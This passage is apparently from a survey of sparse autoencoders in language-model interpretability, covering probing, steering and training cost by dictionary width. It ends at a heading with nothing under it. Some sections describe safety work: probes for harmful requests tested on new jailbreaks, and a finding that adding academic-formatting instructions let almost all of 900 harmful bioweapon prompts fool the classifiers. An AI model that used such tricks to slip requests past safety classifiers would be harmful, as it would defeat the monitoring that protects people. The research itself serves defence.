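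The flat trend may come from how people train SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Probing performance largely levelled off as width increased for ordinary SAEs but kept improving for the paper's method, BeFOND.

BeFOND finds the active latents by adjusting them repeatedly for each activation, without an encoder. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, that part stops counting as evidence for overlapping latents. An ordinary encoder can't fully make this correction because it computes each latent in a single step. BeFOND also adjusts its updates so that rare latents don't learn more slowly than common ones, which should matter most in wide dictionaries.

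With 524,000 latents, BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAEs on probing after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. The compute saving is probably much smaller than the token saving, because BeFOND uses more compute per token. Still, the result suggests that extra latents can improve probes if training uses them well.

Some probing tasks may be too easy to show what a large dictionary adds. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares a trained SAE on Gemma 3 4B with an untrained dictionary taken from the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into scores for vocabulary tokens. On four datasets, the untrained dictionary reached 92–100% of the SAE's accuracy above chance. The datasets cover topics, languages and professions, which individual words often reveal.

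### Do SAE probes beat ordinary probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most when training data was poor. If a few latents correspond to the right concepts, a probe restricted to those latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They tested this in four difficult settings.

| Setting | What they changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
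| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Distribution shift | Test text translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | Often worse |

In the first two settings, they imitated someone who tries several methods and keeps the best. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the baseline with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process, using dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

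With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Including several SAE probes disadvantages them somewhat, because one may score best on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also performed worse on average than logistic regression in direct comparisons. The main results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

Validation data would be a poor guide under label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one failure under distribution shift, a latent in the 131,000-latent SAE identified "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

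They also tried removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant. This helped on two of three tasks, by at most 0.052, much less than the drop caused by the shift. The main problem therefore seems to be that even the relevant latents don't cover the concept in unfamiliar text.

Ordinary linear probes beat SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the best SAE type reached about 0.88. In real models, people's labels may not match the features that the model uses, but such a mismatch can't explain the gap here. The probes had about 2 million labelled activations and only had to find the 4,096 most common features, so the result may not hold for rare features or scarce labels.

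### Detecting harmful requests under new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real safety application. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests. They then tested the probes on different datasets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

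A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite from a small set of meaningful latents. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

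They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation to measure how much relevant information it had lost. The AUC fell by 0.048 on the new prompts, or by 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE, but by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, so testing only on data from the same source would have missed nearly all of the loss. With a fall of 0.048, the probe would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on raw activations.

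Smith and colleagues don't state the widths of the SAEs in these probing tests or compare different widths, so a wider SAE might have lost less. They offer several explanations for the failure, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts and that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations.

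### Why extra latents add so little

A wider dictionary should preserve more of the information a probe needs, because its reconstruction error is lower. To see how a probe on the reconstruction relates to one on the latents, let $\theta$ be the probe's direction and $w_i$ the direction that latent $i$ writes. The probe's score is

$$\theta^\top \hat{x} = \theta^\top b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\,(\theta^\top w_i)$$

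A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is a weighted sum of its latents' values after the activation function, so any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latents. A probe trained directly on the latents can choose its weights freely and may do better than one on the reconstruction, but it can't recover information that the latents have lost.

Average reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether an autoencoder preserves the information about one concept. If the variance in a layer of Gemma 2 2B were spread evenly across its 2,304 dimensions, losing one direction completely would raise the reconstruction error by only about 0.0004. A probe that depended on that direction would be useless, but the scaling curve would barely change.

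Widening the dictionary also gives the probe more ways to overfit. Suppose there are five positive and five negative training examples, and each irrelevant latent has an independent 50% chance of firing on each one. The chance that a latent fires on all five positives and no negatives is 1 in 1,024. A dictionary of 16,384 such latents would contain about 16 that separate the training data perfectly by luck, and a dictionary of 1,048,576 would contain about 1,024. Real latents fire much less often, which makes perfect matches rarer, but the expected number of them still grows in proportion to width.

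With hundreds of examples, perfect matches by luck essentially disappear, but misleading patterns that really exist in the dataset remain. A wider dictionary may have more latents that pick up these patterns.

Feature splitting is a separate problem that more training examples don't solve. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a fruit latent that fires on all of 100 sentences about fruit and on none of 100 others. In a wider dictionary, this latent splits into latents for apples (40 sentences), oranges (30), bananas (20) and other fruit (10).

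| Latents used by the probe | Fruit sentences found (recall) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dictionary: fruit | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wide dictionary: apples | 40% | 0.70 |
| Wide dictionary: apples and oranges | 70% | 0.85 |
| Wide dictionary: all four | 100% | 1.00 |

The apple latent is zero on every sentence about something other than fruit, but it is also zero on the other 60 fruit sentences. Each of those ties counts as half in the AUC, which is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The wide dictionary has lost no information about fruit, but the probe now needs four latents to match what one did before. It also needs enough examples of bananas and other fruit to learn weights for those latents. Absorption lowers recall in a similar way, because a general latent fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover.

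Splitting should therefore hurt one-latent probes most and 128-latent probes much less. It may also hurt less in OpenAI's test, which used latents' values before the activation function. An apple latent that doesn't quite fire on "orange" could still have a higher value on "orange" than on "car". This might partly explain why OpenAI's scores improved with width while those on Gemma hardly changed, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

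### Where latents did better

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported more favourable results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests about biological weapons, using SAEs on a small model and an SAE with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They added biology text to the SAEs' training data and max-pooled each latent, taking its highest value over the whole prompt.

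These classifiers matched or slightly beat raw-activation probes on artificially generated prompts, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where they reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The "living room" result was the opposite, so how well latents work on translated text probably depends on the concept and on how the SAE was trained.

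The baseline explains some of the difference from later studies. For raw activations, Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each entry over the prompt, but these maximums rarely mean much because single entries rarely do. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary last-token probe on 2.2% of tasks. With max-pooling, SAE probes won on 19.6%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when both SAE probes and baselines could use either last-token or whole-prompt methods and an attention probe was added to the baselines.

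The studies differ in pooling, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that studies of SAE classifiers also differ in their choice of latents, classifiers and baselines, so the positive and negative results don't necessarily conflict.

### Latents can expose flaws in the data

One clear practical advantage of a probe on latents is that a person can look up what each latent responds to. When Smith and colleagues inspected the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to detect question marks. They found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the ordinary linear probe too.

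Bricken and colleagues found a latent for instructions about academic formatting that their latent classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They wrote three such instructions and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 prompts fooled both this classifier and the one on raw activations, so studying the latent revealed a weakness in a probe that didn't use the SAE.

As a comparison, they looked for phrases that strongly activated the most important single entries of the raw activation. The phrases they found, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", fooled the classifiers far less often. A better comparison would have looked for text that activates the whole linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for a probe meant to distinguish AI-written text from human text. They had learned from a latent that the AI-written examples were more likely to end in a full stop.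 They found the same reliance on punctuation when they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

They also found one latent with an AUC of about 0.99 on three different news categories, apparently because it responded to text length. Anyone who saw only the score might have thought the SAE had learned news topics.

Their most promising example is a latent from a dictionary with 1 million latents. It seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes on a standard grammar dataset were labeling errors. A majority vote of three language models marked about 25% of the labels as wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

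But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. The example shows that a latent in a very wide dictionary can be useful, but it doesn't show that finding this latent required a dictionary of a million.

A latent that predicts a label well may have little effect on the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used probes to predict whether deleting a latent would make a given answer more or less likely. The probes predicted the direction correctly for only 17–35% of the deletions that had any effect.

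## Do wider dictionaries steer models better?

There is little evidence that wider dictionaries steer models better, partly because few experiments vary width alone. AxBench, a large steering benchmark, doesn't compare widths on the same model, and neither do two papers that dispute its results. In the most direct comparison, on an astronomy model, the best width depended on how many latents were active, and reconstruction error didn't predict which dictionaries would steer well.

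### How steering with a latent works

To steer with latent $i$, researchers usually add a multiple of the direction it writes, $w_i$, to the activation $x$ while the model generates text:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_i$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Researchers can also hold the latent's value at $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by running the SAE, replacing the latent's value $z_i$ with $\alpha$, decoding, and adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. All the other latents then cancel:

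$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, w_i$$

The SAE's reconstruction error appears in neither formula. If two dictionaries contain the same latent, steering with it has the same effect in both, even if one has twice the reconstruction error. Lower error can help only indirectly, if the training that reduces it also produces better directions. The error matters directly when researchers pass the steered reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding the error back, as in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). A wider dictionary could then help because its lower error would disturb the model less.

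Stronger steering usually makes the concept more prominent but the answer worse, so a good score has to reflect both. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

When Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with an alcohol latent, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. With a China latent, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

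AxBench penalises side effects only when they make the answer worse. Duan (2026) measures them more directly, as stability and collateral, in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Stability is how similar a latent's effect on the next-token scores is across passages. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores.

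### How SAEs did on AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to compute the score.

Most of the competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and uses the result as the steering direction. LoRA fine-tunes small matrices added to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and producing it. The table shows averages over the four layers and how well each method detected the concept in text.

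| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Difference-in-means also beat them on average, though it won on only 59% of concepts. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions of the latents, which tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

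The dictionaries had about 16,000 latents for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. SAEs averaged 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model. Difference-in-means, which doesn't use a dictionary, scored 0.238 and 0.240, so SAEs reached 69% of its score on both models. This is weak evidence that eight times the width made little difference, because the subject model and the list of concepts also changed.

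AxBench also can't test whether wider dictionaries cover more concepts, which may be the main benefit of width. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of the dictionaries' own latents, so every concept already had a latent. Someone who wanted to steer towards a rare concept might find a latent for it only in a wide dictionary.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that detect something in the input from latents that drive the output. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". Steering with it did little at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at higher ones, as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer promotes words for hair, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

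To find latents that drive the model's output, Arad and colleagues list the 20 vocabulary tokens that each latent's writing direction promotes most. They then turn the latent up while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how likely the model is to produce one of those tokens. This output score needs only one run of the model per latent. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, high output scores occurred mostly in later layers, and few latents scored highly as both detectors and drivers.

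Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B on AxBench's concepts using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They call this a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. But their own test without the filter gave 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved the scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

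They suggest that the rest of the difference came from different instructions or an unstable judge. In either case, their SAE scores can't safely be compared with the published scores for other methods, which they didn't rerun. Difference-in-means might also have improved if they had rerun it. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the other methods had to handle every concept.

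Even so, the improvement from filtering seems real. In a separate test on dictionaries of 16,000 latents, removing latents with low output scores raised the average success of those that remained, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Arad and colleagues didn't compare dictionary widths.

### A rebuttal that also changed the concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen say in the full title of their paper that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They used dictionaries of 131,000 latents at two layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with only about ten latents active per token. They matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, rather than using automated descriptions. A latent matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it fired predicted the tag well. They removed latents with very low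 output scores and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

On several of the sites, these latents steered much better than Wu and colleagues found for SAEs, and about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. But the tags were probably easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's descriptions. Easier concepts probably don't explain the whole improvement, because the latents' concept ratings, which don't depend on fluency or instruction-following, came close to those for prompting. Difference-in-means might have done better on these tags too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results only with its published AxBench scores.

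They also started from latents that worked well and found concepts to match, whereas AxBench started from a list of concepts. Their result shows that a wide dictionary contains some good steering directions, but not how likely someone is to find one for a concept they need. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen compared dictionaries with different numbers of active latents and found little difference, but they didn't vary the width.

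They believe AxBench used one steering strength for every latent, and they count choosing a separate strength for each latent as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this change probably explains little of the gap.

### Why good detectors can steer badly

AxBench provides strong evidence that detecting a concept and producing it are different abilities. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as difference-in-means, but scored less than half as high on steering.

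A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation is the sum of a concept of strength $s$ along $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated signal of strength $t$ along $(1, 1)$:

$$x = s\,(1,0) + t\,(1,1) = (s+t,\; t)$$

The best detector is $(1, -1)$, because its dot product with $x$ is exactly $s$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activation raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $t$ by 1. The detector has to subtract the unrelated signal $t$ to measure the concept cleanly, so steering along it also changes $t$.

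Steering with SAEs avoids this mistake because each latent has separate directions for detecting and writing, and researchers steer with the decoder's writing direction. Jørgensen and Hansen argue similarly for treating the decoder's directions as the learned features.

An SAE feature's decoder direction isn't necessarily good for steering. The usual SAE loss trains it to explain variance at one layer, not to affect the model's output, and the output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. A wider dictionary trained with the same loss still isn't optimized for directions with a greater effect on the output.

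Steering with a latent can also have a strong effect that differs from what the latent detects. Arad and colleagues found a latent that fires on "contact" but makes the model write "lenses" when used for steering. This makes sense because a model that predicts the next word represents "contact" partly to predict what follows it.

Training a direction on outputs alone isn't enough for good steering. Wu and colleagues also tested a steering vector trained only to make the desired responses more likely. It scored 0.026, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1, which is trained jointly for detection and output.

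Steering also depends on layer depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model failed to respond at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Comparisons of widths must therefore use the same layer and a suitable range of strengths.

### Two experiments that vary the width

Duan compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The layers, text, steering strength and number of latents tested stayed the same. Duan aimed to predict a latent's side effects before steering, using statistics such as how close its direction is to those of other latents and how often it fires with them.

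These statistics predicted side effects at both widths, but they were less useful for choosing latents from the wider dictionary. In the narrower one, the 25 latents with the smallest predicted side effects had collateral of 0.209, compared with 0.281 for the 25 with the largest. In the wider one, the figures were 0.248 and 0.293, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The collateral figures don't show which dictionary is cleaner, because Duan also widened the later SAE used to count the affected latents. Stability, which doesn't depend on that SAE, averaged about 0.21 for the narrower dictionary and 0.24 for the wider one across the groups Duan tested. This hints that latents in the wider dictionary have slightly more consistent effects, but the groups weren't random samples of latents, and Duan didn't test whether the difference was significant.

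*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests width more directly. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images and from a map of where survey software detected objects. Shifting the map makes the model's brightness estimate collapse, even though the image hasn't changed. Kendiukhov built steering vectors of equal length from the latents that fired most selectively when the map was correct, and measured how much of the lost brightness they restored.

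| Width | Recovery, k = 16 | Recovery, k = 32 (mean of three runs) | Recovery, k = 64 | Reconstruction error, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 39% | 57% | 63% | 0.049 |
| 8,192 | 37% | 31% | 54% | 0.032 |
| 32,768 | 75% | 59% | 36% | 0.049 |

With 32 active latents (k = 32), the middle width had the lowest reconstruction error and by far the worst steering. The widest dictionary was best at k = 16 and the narrowest was best at k = 64, but those results come from single training runs. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed recovery by up to 18 percentage points, so some of these width trends may be noise.

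Across all 15 dictionaries, the correlation between reconstruction error and recovery is about +0.33. If anything, dictionaries with higher error steered slightly better, but 15 points are too few to establish a relationship. The dictionary that steered best had the highest error, and only about a tenth of its latents were alive.

Width is still a poor predictor even when counting only live latents. At k = 32, the widest dictionary had about 9,000 live latents and the middle one about 7,300, yet the widest recovered nearly twice as much.

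Difference-in-means restored 64% of the lost brightness, beating 13 of the 15 dictionaries. The median dictionary restored 12 percentage points less, a gap smaller than the largest difference between seeds. Researchers who tested only one dictionary could therefore have concluded either that SAEs beat difference-in-means or that they lose to it. These results come from one layer of one unusual model, and Kendiukhov chose latents by when they fired. Arad and colleagues' results suggest that choosing them by their effects might have worked better.

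### What happens when 90% of the latents disappear?

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-70M, with and without a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, only 1,699 latents remained, but steering success roughly doubled.

They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE, had a language model explain them, and steered with each explained latent on three prompts. Another model judged that the output had become more related to the explanation in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

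However, all 300 latents from the ordinary SAE had valid explanations, compared with only 185 from the smaller one, and the success rates exclude latents without explanations. If those latents count as failures, the smaller dictionary's success rate falls to 8.0%, and its lead over the ordinary SAE's 6.3% could be due to chance. This may be too harsh, since an unexplained latent might still have a clear effect, but someone looking for a latent to steer with would have trouble using it.

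The ordinary dictionary also has nearly ten times as many live latents. At these rates, it would contain several times as many successful steering directions, although many might be near-duplicates. The smaller dictionary is better for someone who picks a latent at random, but the ordinary one might be better for someone who can test many latents and keep the best.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer latents. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents from the start would test this, but they left that for future work. Without that test, we can't rule out that the weight penalty improved the surviving latents in some other way.

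### Steering with many latents at once

Most of these tests steer with one latent at a time, which could put wide dictionaries at a disadvantage. If a latent for days of the week splits into seven, one for each day, steering with the Tuesday latent pushes the model towards Tuesday as well as towards days of the week in general.

Suppose each day's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the general weekday direction, and the parts specific to each day are perpendicular to one another. A push of length 1 along the Tuesday direction moves the activation 0.7 along the general weekday direction and 0.71 along the part specific to Tuesday. Averaging all seven directions keeps the 0.7 but shrinks the day-specific part to 0.27. The wide dictionary can still steer towards weekdays fairly cleanly, but only if someone finds all seven directions.

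*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks, choosing the latents that best predicted a behaviour wasn't the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that adding split latents to the selection could help.

Using many latents also worked well in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared activations on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, and kept the latents that changed consistently. They then steered the model by reversing those changes. On four chat models, this balanced safety and usefulness better than steering with the average difference in raw activations.

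Assogba and colleagues' method amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation, because the decoder is linear apart from its offset. They use the SAE to choose which parts of the average difference to keep. They often needed tens to hundreds of latents for an effective defence, so tests of single latents may underestimate what a wide dictionary can do for behaviours this broad.

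## What does a million-latent dictionary cost, and is it worth it?

Training a million-latent dictionary on one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. The compute becomes substantial when researchers train dictionaries for every layer, at several sparsity levels, or with many more latents. A dictionary this wide can be worth training if many people will use it to look for rare or unexpected concepts. For most other uses, 16,000 to 262,000 latents seem to work about as well.

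### From one dollar to a fifth of GPT-3

Training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B, for 200 million tokens, costs roughly a dollar of GPU time. Longer runs are still affordable for a university group. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens in about 12 hours each on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAEs to help choose training data for language models, reports that training a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B took 116 hours on the older A100. A narrower dictionary for a slightly smaller Qwen model took 352 hours on the same text, so training time at this scale depends on much more than width.

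For OpenAI's run with 16 million latents, Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens and split the work 512 ways, because the dictionary was far too large for one GPU. OpenAI hasn't published the dimension of GPT-4's activations, but if it were 10,000, the dictionary would have about 336 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-3. TopK also has to find the largest values across the whole dictionary, so the GPUs had to exchange candidates on every batch. Gao and colleagues say that a simple implementation could have been ten times slower.

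Gemma Scope needed so much compute and storage mainly because it covers many places in the models. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, but Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Storage is most useful when many SAEs train on the same activations. It makes less sense for someone who knows the exact settings in advance or whose disks are too slow, since training one SAE at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

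McDougall and colleagues needed about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

### One layer, then all 42

Training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter per token. An SAE has about $2nd$ parameters, because each of its $n$ latents has one direction to detect and one to write, each with $d$ entries. Gemma 2 9B has activations with 3,584 entries, and Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, so one of them takes

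$$6 \times (2 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \times 3{,}584) \times (16 \times 10^9) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

Google trained the model, which has about 9.2 billion parameters, on about 8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that training took about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

| Training run | Operations | Share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, 4 billion tokens, one layer | $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.0006% |
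| 1 million latents, 16 billion tokens, one layer | $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.16% |
| 1 million latents, 16 billion tokens, all 42 layers | $3.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B itself | $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% |

Seven percent of the model's training compute is a lot for an analysis tool, but a well-funded laboratory could supply it. Gemma Scope, however, covers three places in each layer at several sparsity levels. Doing that with a million latents in every SAE, at five sparsity levels, would take about as much compute as training the model. This may be why Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent SAEs at only three layers in each of the 2B and 9B models and at none in the 27B model.

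The estimate leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations. Running the whole of Gemma 2 9B on 16 billion tokens takes about $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 40% of the compute used to train the million-latent SAE. For the 16,384-latent SAE, producing the activations takes about 25 times as much compute as training on them, so the narrow SAE needs 256 times less compute than the million-latent one only if it can share activations with other SAEs.

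Lowering the error much further would take a prohibitive amount of compute. With 32 active latents, OpenAI's fits for GPT-4 imply that halving the reducible error takes about 71 times as many latents and 1,100 times the compute. If the same exponents held for Gemma, going from one million latents to about 74 million at a single layer would take $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, nearly twice the compute used to train the model. On GPT-4, halving the reducible error would lower the total error only from about 0.36 to 0.28, because the irreducible error would stay the same.

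Templeton and colleagues similarly thought that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were probably orders of magnitude too small to capture all its features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They called this untenable without more efficient methods.

If compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, the Gemma estimate suggests that training a dictionary of about 5 million latents at each of the 42 layers would take as much compute as training the model itself. Anthropic's largest dictionary was already wider than that, but it covered only one layer.

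### Paying for latents that never fire

Some of this compute and memory goes to latents that no longer fire by the end of training. The share of these dead latents in Anthropic's dictionaries rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 65% at 34 million, so the largest dictionary had about 22 million dead latents. OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million had only 7% dead, which left about 15.6 million working latents. This is a third more than Anthropic got from twice the width, although the two dictionaries were trained on different models and use different sparsity methods.

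Anthropic suggested in early 2024 that the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. When such a latent fires, it adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training pushes its value down. Eventually it stops firing and gets no gradient that could bring it back. TopK has no penalty, but a latent that never makes the top k also gets no gradient.

Tied initialisation gives each latent a better start by making it write along the same direction it detects. Suppose an activation has length 1, and a new latent detects a component of 0.3. If the latent writes 0.3 along the same direction, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.91. If it writes 0.3 along a direction perpendicular to the activation, the error rises to 1.09, and training will reduce the latent's activation. The two directions can diverge during training.

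The auxiliary loss revives latents that die anyway. On each token, Gao and colleagues took the dead latents with the highest values, typically 512 of them, and trained them to reconstruct what the live ones had missed:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error $e$. Training them to reconstruct this error gives them a gradient towards something the dictionary lacks. It adds only about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already calculated their values.

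Ghost grads, an earlier remedy from Anthropic, worked on a similar principle. It helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in Anthropic's first experiments on larger ones, so a remedy that works on a small model may need retesting at scale. A revived latent also may still not be useful, since it could fire only once in several million tokens and not represent any particular feature.

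### Cheaper ways to train

The sparse GPU code from Gao and colleagues speeds up everything except the encoder. At best, it would cut the million-latent estimate from $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations to $1.2 \times 10^{20}$.

McDougall and colleagues used a variant of that code for dictionaries that span several layers. Without it, compute would have grown with the square of the number of layers. They also initialized the multi-layer dictionaries from latents of trained single-layer ones, and the SAEs for chat models from those for the base models, which made training converge faster.

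*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reduces the encoder's compute as well by splitting the dictionary into smaller "expert" SAEs. A small router sends each activation to a single expert. With eight experts, each token uses an eighth of the dictionary and about an eighth of the compute.

On GPT-2 small, with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often matched the error of TopK SAEs while using about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. Some features occur in all sorts of text, so several experts learn their own copies. Between 5% and 10% of Switch SAE latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in an ordinary TopK SAE.

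A Switch SAE with 65,536 latents reconstructed the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than TopK did, with an error of 0.045 against 0.039. On attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2, Switch SAEs did considerably worse. Mudide and colleagues found the latents about as interpretable as TopK's at equal compute, but they didn't test steering or circuit analysis, where duplicate latents could cause problems. So although Switch SAE latents take less compute, each is somewhat less useful, and a Switch SAE represents fewer different things than its width suggests.

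*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reduces the encoder's compute by combining smaller components into latents with an approximate logical AND. It reports more interpretable latents but also a trade-off with reconstruction, and its experiments covered only mid-sized models.

### A million latents on one GPU

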